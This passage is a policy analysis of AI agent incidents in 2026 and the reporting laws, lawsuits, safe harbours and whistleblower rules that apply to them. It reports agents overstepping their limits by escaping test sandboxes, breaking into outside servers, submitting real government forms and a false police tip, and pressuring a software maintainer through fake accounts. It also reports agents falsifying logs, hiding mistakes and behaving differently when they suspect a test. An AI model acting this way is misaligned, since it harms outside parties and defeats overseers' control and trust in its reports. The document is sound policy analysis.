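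Late detection also allows a failure to repeat. In another test, Claude was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, Claude found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted one application in May and 19 more in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the department said the incident had not compromised its systems. If someone had noticed the first application and corrected the test, Claude would probably not have submitted the other 19.

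Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both cases, along with others in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

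Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This may encourage victims to cooperate, but it makes the company's judgement of the harm harder to check. In the Philadelphia case, the police could confirm the date and the spam marking from their own records.

### Replaying a failure

A record of one failure seldom proves what caused it. But investigators of an AI incident, unlike those of an aircraft crash, can put the same model back in the same situation many times and change one detail.

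The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a failure in one of its own tests. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

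One possible explanation was that the model thought the target was part of the exercise, as Claude had in most of Anthropic's break-ins. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not make the model attack less often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance therefore seems a poor explanation for this incident, though it may explain some of Anthropic's.

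Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Investigators can also compare separate records of the same event. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training an experimental agent called ROME when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that they first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. They identified the agent as the source after matching the times of the firewall's alerts to their training records. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in July when they treated the agents' activity as a server problem. Security staff may need to consider from the start whether their company's own models are responsible.

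### Who decides what becomes public

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, which is when a model's goals or actions depart from what people intended. It disclosed six more incidents at the same time. Wheatley reports that all six happened in the previous six months, while the models were still in development. Agents invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes.

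OpenAI argued that decisions about the pace of AI development should depend on evidence that people outside the leading companies can examine. The six incidents it published provide some of that evidence, but they can't show how often models behave this way. To estimate that, outsiders would need to know how many tests OpenAI searched, how thoroughly it searched them and how it chose which incidents to publish.

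Most of the evidence about the failures of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them, or from people those companies invited in. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the UK AI Security Institute are exceptions because they had their own records. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish much of what they found, whether or not the law required a report. A developer that never searched its records, or that found a break-in and kept quiet, would not appear among these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be prominent here because of how much they search and publish, as well as how their models behave.

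## What AI reporting laws require, tested on the 2026 cases

No law in force in July 2026 clearly required OpenAI to tell the public that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California has the first US law on reporting failures of the most advanced AI models, but state officials decided that the break-in fell below its threshold. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules cover more kinds of harm. The US federal government now has a definition that closely fits the break-in, but it appeared three months later, in voluntary guidance.

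### California: four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, there are four kinds:

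- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or copies them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

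A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

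The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report need only include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to analyze the root cause or tell the victim. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

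Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers, and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It must also produce an annual summary without names. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reporting rules don't give the office power to stop a test or order a repair.

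Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state could have learned from such a summary before July that agents were getting around OpenAI's controls, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

The list of incidents is narrow because legislators cut it back. In response to the bill's opponents, they limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

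### New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in their Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It largely adopts California's definitions but shortens the usual deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

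The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have required reports in more cases. It covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Negotiations with the governor then brought the law closer to California's.

### The European Union's two duties

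The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both depend on the term "serious incident", which means a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
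- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The company that provides the system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The company has 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

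Hardly anyone has to file an Article 73 report yet, because in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

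The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, turns that phrase into deadlines. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
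| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports include a root-cause analysis, which California does not require. Following the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show that it meets Article 55 in another way.

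### US federal rules: guidance, a warning and bills

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes more general laws that might apply. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

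OpenAI and Hugging Face were private companies in July, so the stock-market rule did not apply to either. Anthropic has since gone public and now has to follow it.

On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. Three of its ten practices cover reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

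The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Three features make this much wider than California's list:

- The limits can be implicit, so an operator need not have foreseen and forbidden the action.
- The event can happen during development, testing or use.
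- It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

An agent's actions do not count as the main cause of a control incident if an attacker tricked or programmed the agent into taking them, because the agent was in a sense following instructions. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

According to Hoefer, the agencies also recommend keeping logs that an agent can't alter, reconstructing what it did, finding the root cause, and strengthening controls before the system runs again. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart work, and warn companies against relying only on AI to watch other AI. These recommendations address the failures at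 OpenAI quite directly, since on-call staff let a run continue in June and agents falsified parts of their logs.

The White House has taken a harsher tone than the agencies. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in October, demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, so the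 demand for immediate disclosure carries no specific penalty.

Merken and Scarcella describe a US federal bill that would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A separate proposal would give developers a duty of care to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that they were taking precautions.

### China

China's main reporting duties concern computer networks and online content. Since November 2025, companies that operate networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. Providers of public generative AI services must also report illegal content or use they discover. Neither duty was designed for cases where an AI agent escapes from a test.

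In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain written safety policies. They argue that such policies would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing system for handling emergencies.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each set of rules

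| Rules | Status in July 2026 | Result for the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | State officials put it below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | Probably the same as in California |
| EU Article 73 | Postponed | Not covered, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | In force, but without fines until August | OpenAI notified the EU |
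| US federal practices | Not yet published | Fits the definition of a control incident, but reporting is voluntary |
| China's network rules | In force | Not covered, because the networks were outside China |

On 10 August a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This is plainly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct that counts towards a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

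SB 53's provision on deception is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require any harm. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

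This provision would have required OpenAI to report if the agents used deceptive techniques against it to get around its controls or monitoring, and if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR found that agents had made some logs show a different command from the one they ran, which is good evidence of deception. METR published this finding in late August, after the hearing. SB 53 gives no test for whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, so that is a matter of judgement. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that doesn't explain which part of the provision the break-in failed to meet.

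In the EU, the result depends on the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which can include an attack on another company's servers even if nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. That could explain why OpenAI notified the EU but not California. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had to report, since a company may do so to be safe or to keep a regulator's goodwill.

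In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier, wider California bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request or its controls failed critically, and if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in increased that risk.

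### Does EU law reach research and testing?

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. OpenAI was testing models internally, and at least one of them was unreleased. On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover what that model did in the test.

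There are at least three replies. First, KQED reports that the models involved also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished from its "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion doesn't obviously cover further tests of it. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". That wording would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Third, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

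A final reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This reply looks weaker because, in the Act, that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in an isolated test environment.

The unreleased model is the clearest test of the law. If the Commission can't require reports about it, developers won't have to tell the EU about failures before release, when most of the known break-ins of 2026 occurred. Even if the Commission can require them, it may struggle to punish what happened in July. Its power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began only on 2 August.

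### The other cases of 2026

The laws apply to Anthropic's break-ins during security tests in much the same way as to OpenAI's. They injured nobody, so the only provision of SB 53 that might apply is the one on deception. In most of the break-ins, Claude believed it was in a simulation, so it is hard to argue that it deceived Anthropic. The Code's category for cyberattacks could apply if a breach that exposed several hundred rows of data counts as "serious".

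The false police tip and the visa applications fall below both the Californian and the European thresholds because they did no serious harm. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident under the federal definition, because the model left a practice environment and entered a live government process. Whether the police tip counts as one depends on the word "implicit". Anthropic had not told Claude to avoid submitting forms, but nobody running a test would have wanted it to send invented evidence to detectives.

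The UK AI Security Institute's test exposes another gap in SB 53. Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project. This was deceptive, but the provision covers only deception of the model's developer, Anthropic, and the maintainer did not work there. The federal definition would require the model to have compromised its operator's controls, and the operator in this case was the institute, which ran the test, not Anthropic.

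### Whether a deadline would have helped

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found the stolen credentials on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day, well before any of these rules would have required a report. A strict deadline would not have brought out the main facts any sooner.

Deadlines could have mattered for the earlier warnings if those had been reportable. The break-in began on 11 July, and the table shows when reports on two of the warnings would have been due.

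| Warning | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 5-day rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find agents using a server as a message board, 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Staff find signs that agents had taken control of the server, 5 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |

California's 15-day reporting deadline would have been too long in both cases. A report filed 72 hours after the June discovery would have arrived 11 days before the break-in. But someone at the agency would have needed to recognize why the discovery mattered, which OpenAI's own staff had not done. The agency would also have needed a way to make OpenAI pause.

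All these reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers an incident. Mandatory monitoring would make early discovery more likely, and OpenAI itself has asked for it.

### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a British-American research group, starts from the Hugging Face case. The public learned about it because the companies chose to speak, and neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation. GovAI makes seven recommendations:

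1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
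7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these address something that went wrong in 2026. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were attacking it, and better tracing would fix that. METR had to agree not to examine OpenAI's response to the early warnings, but an investigator with legal powers could have insisted on examining it. Rules on preserving data would help investigators only if agents couldn't alter the logs, so the rules would need to cover how companies protect records as well as how long they keep them.

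Extending reporting laws to training, evaluation and internal use would probably make the most difference, because it would settle the dispute over research in the EU. That change would achieve little by itself in California, where SB 53 already covers internal use. The break-in fell outside SB 53 because it did not cause the degree of harm the law requires. California would also have to require reports of near misses, or at least of break-ins that injure nobody.

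The industry has its own channel for sharing lessons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but says the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that runs the arrangement, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information should promptly reach whoever can act on it. A private agreement can spread a technical warning quickly, but it leaves out the public and any developer that isn't a member.

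OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require stricter cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring of new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for security duties for companies that host models or build products on them.

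California might be able to widen its rules without a new statute. According to the version of the law on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but violates state law if it fails to meet them. If the federal practices qualified, they would bind any developer that opted in, but few would have a reason to do so because the federal definition is so much broader.

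### The case against wider duties

One objection is cost. OpenAI says its new safeguards for training and evaluation have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that smaller competitors may find such costs harder to absorb, so a rule that OpenAI supports could also protect its lead. But most of these costs come from monitoring and security. Reporting something a company has already found is cheap by comparison, and legislators could require reports from every frontier developer and reserve the expensive monitoring duties for the largest.

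Wider duties could also produce more reports than anyone can use. Johnson writes that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. A thousand escapes in three months would mean about 330 reports a month, roughly 3% of the 11,000 that NASA's aviation system receives. But AI reports could take much longer to read if other cases resemble the Hugging Face case, which involved tens of thousands of messages.

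A regulator can limit the reporting burden by sorting events by severity. It might ask for a prompt report on a break-in and a monthly list of lesser events, much as US road safety officials do for self-driving car crashes. This requires an agreed severity scale, which the federal agencies list as future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) adds that the division of responsibilities among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users still needs clarifying.

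The remaining objection is that governments may write the wrong rules if they act too early. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", since hasty rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed. They value SB 53 partly as a way out of this dilemma, because it makes companies disclose information that can guide later rules. On this view, incident reporting is one of the safer things to require early, as it commits the government to much less than rules about how to build models.

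The argument works only if the evidence arrives. SB 53 produced no report on the best-known AI failure of its first year. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chairs the committee responsible for the law, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. An annual summary that lists no incidents could mean that none occurred, that none met the reporting threshold, or that developers did not report them.

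Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. Each year a state agency must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to do this for "critical safety incident".

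## Lawsuits, safe harbours and whistleblower protection for AI developers

State officials decided that California's AI reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but the state still sued the company over it. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit on 16 November 2026. Three weeks later, the White House told federal agencies to look for ways to protect companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents. An AI developer that finds a failure now has to consider how much a lawsuit could cost and whether reporting the failure would raise or lower that cost.

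### California's suit against OpenAI

California began investigating OpenAI after the break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws are much older than modern AI and don't depend on the thresholds in SB 53.

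Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment after removing the safeguards it puts on its public products. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of these tests, and that it broke its own internal policies. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health databases.

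Much of this account matches what OpenAI and METR published in August, including the hundreds of agents involved, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the warnings in the preceding weeks. It differs on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have found out only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published timeline, the company's own security alert on 19 July led staff to the stolen credentials a day later. In both accounts, OpenAI took about a week to notice.

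The most important new fact is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In September it had published six incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in. If both figures count the same kind of event, those disclosures covered fewer than one in ten. The larger figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "lost control" and the number of tests, and many of the incidents may have been trivial.

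Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI had not replied to CyberScoop's request for comment when Johnson (2026) reported the suit in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. The company's earlier statements suggest that the two sides will disagree about what it knew. In August it accepted that the early signals should have led to a faster response, but described its staff as not realising what they were seeing. Bonta alleges that the company knew the danger and went ahead.

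### Will the suit make companies say less?

Other developers may conclude that disclosing their mistakes exposes them to lawsuits. OpenAI published a long, dated account of its mistakes, and within three months the state was suing over the same events. A cautious lawyer might now advise a company to publish only a short summary, or not to count its losses of control, because it can't be made to hand over a count it doesn't have.

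On the other hand, companies may disclose little without a threat. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI escapes. The public learned of the 80 incidents because an official with subpoena power asked. This fits the economic model of self-reporting, in which a firm confesses only if silence is risky. It also fits the finding that polluters disclosed more after enforcement.

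The suit probably encourages companies to disclose failures that outsiders can see and discourages them from disclosing others. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, so California could have sued even if OpenAI had published nothing, and disclosure did OpenAI relatively little harm. But if a victim has not noticed an intrusion, as in two of Anthropic's cases, disclosure could lead to a lawsuit that would otherwise never be filed.

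Bonta could reduce the second effect by asking for lower penalties for what OpenAI volunteered and higher ones for what it withheld. If a settlement made this distinction explicit, other developers would learn how the state will treat them.

Congress may soon ask similar questions. House Democrats have signalled plans to investigate AI companies over the hacks, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A congressional committee can demand a count of incidents without seeking a fine, so it may give companies less reason to resist than a lawsuit does. Its findings could still embarrass them or help someone else sue.

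### The federal government changes direction

The White House has taken several positions on liability in 2026. In March it asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation over AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September its plan for overseeing the most powerful models included no process for companies to tell the public about incidents involving unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By mid-October the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026).

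The emphasis moved towards protection when the Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November, though press accounts disagree about whom it wanted to protect. According to LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), the task force encouraged regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) gives a narrower version, which is safer to rely on because it is clearly based on a statement from an administration spokesperson. Members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. For AI developers, they discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing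 Act Nears* (2026) notes that these were discussions and that Reuters described no new rule or legal protection.

In a memo on 7 December, the White House told agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity incidents and to encourage voluntary information sharing (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The effort will last 12 months and cover incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose (Stan 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies must still fix the weaknesses they report. Agencies have not yet proposed how they will ease liability, so a company that reports now can't know what protection it will get.

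The memo may not help AI developers much. The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) quotes the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, as addressing the memo to operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors". A victim such as Hugging Face would benefit most clearly. OpenAI would have been reporting an attack by its own agents, and an agency might treat that report as an admission of wrongdoing rather than a warning.

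The memo is also a stopgap in case Congress fails to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. This law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It expires on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

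The 2015 law would probably protect a developer that explained how its agents broke into a server, but probably not one that explained why staff let the test continue after an alert. The second explanation is at least as useful to other developers.

### What a safe harbour for AI would have to settle

A safe harbour can protect the act of reporting, limit the use of a report as evidence, or reduce the penalty for the failure itself. The 2015 law protects the act of reporting, so nobody can sue a bank for properly sharing a warning, but customers can still sue over the breach. The NTSB's accident reports cannot be used as evidence in damages lawsuits. The EPA's Audit Policy reduces the penalty. The table compares three existing schemes.

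| | Pilots' reports to NASA | EPA Audit Policy, 1995 version | 2015 cyber-sharing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it removes | FAA fines and licence suspensions | The part of an EPA fine that reflects seriousness | Lawsuits over the sharing itself |
| Binds states and private plaintiffs? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline | 10 days | 10 days | None |
| Repair | Not required | Within 60 days | Not required |
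| What forfeits protection | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a recent violation | Actual or potential serious harm | Ignoring the law's rules for sharing |

A safe harbour that covers only some liabilities may not persuade a developer to report an AI failure. Suppose an unreported failure has a 20% chance of coming to light, and would then cost the developer $2 million in federal penalties, $3 million in state penalties and $5 million in damages to victims. Staying silent costs $2 million on average. If the federal government waives its own penalties but the report becomes public, reporting costs $8 million, so the developer stays silent. A waiver would have to cover at least 80% of the $10 million total to change its decision.

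Confidentiality can partly replace a waiver. If the federal agency waives its penalties and keeps the report secret, and the chance of exposure stays at 20%, reporting costs the developer $1.6 million on average, which is less than the cost of staying silent. That advantage disappears if reporting raises the chance of exposure above 25%, perhaps because the agency shares its files with the states.

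A presidential memo can direct federal agencies, but it can't stop Bonta or a private plaintiff from suing. Only Congress could override their claims nationally, and that would make victims pay for a developer's mistake, which would be hard to justify. Congress could instead waive the penalties but keep the right to compensation, so that a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its losses. In the example, the developer would still owe $5 million after a public report, so it would report only if the incident had at least a 50% chance of being exposed anyway. Keeping the report confidential would remove that deterrent, but victims can't claim compensation for an intrusion nobody tells them about.

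Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. If the reporting deadline ran from the date of the event, a company in that position would get no protection and would have little reason to search its old records. A deadline that runs from discovery avoids this problem. The rule also needs a limit for cases that outsiders have already uncovered. Hugging Face's investigators had the name of OpenAI's server in their evidence before OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, so a large penalty discount for that disclosure would have achieved little.

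OpenAI's agents reached the internet again less than two days after the company repaired its server in July. That failed repair would have qualified for a safe harbour that required only a promise to repair. A regulator could instead ask the developer to keep the test paused until it has replayed the failure on the repaired system. The regulator should not demand proof that the failure will never recur. Models fail probabilistically, so no developer could be sure of qualifying.

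A safe harbour that excluded reckless developers would be hard to apply to a case like OpenAI's. Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed" warnings, and it could lose protection if it ignored them but keep it if it missed them. A clearer rule would depend on what the developer had already reported. A company that knew of warnings would keep its protection only if it had reported them before something worse happened. This would give developers a reason to report near misses early. Developers that file false or deliberately incomplete reports should also lose protection.

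GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours makes sense because studies of earlier leniency schemes often couldn't separate the schemes' effects from those of other changes. The government could announce the pilot's start and end dates in advance and publish the number and severity of reports before, during and after it. These counts would be weak evidence because there are so few frontier developers. Checking whether the protected reports described failures that officials had not known about would be more informative.

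Critics doubt that leniency suits AI companies. In a comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a reader argued that lawmakers would find it hard to offer immunity after a summer of escapes. The reader also noted that an AI oversight body that relies on volunteers lacks the independent view of air traffic controllers, who can see an aircraft without waiting for the pilot to report. An aviation-style bargain would therefore work better if other people could expose failures that developers hide.

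### Employees who report to the government

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on any investigation.

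The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude an engineer who comes across a problem by chance. It also doesn't cover contractors, or an employee who goes to a journalist, as an anonymous OpenAI employee did. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

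An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the state in June that agents were using a server as a message board would have needed reason to believe that this posed a danger on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to argue. Otherwise, the employee would have needed to suspect a violation of SB 53, such as a failure to follow OpenAI's published safety framework. The employee would probably have wanted to consult a lawyer before reporting, which takes time and money.

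The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. It has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. If a company punishes someone who reported, the company has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities fail to act on a report. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

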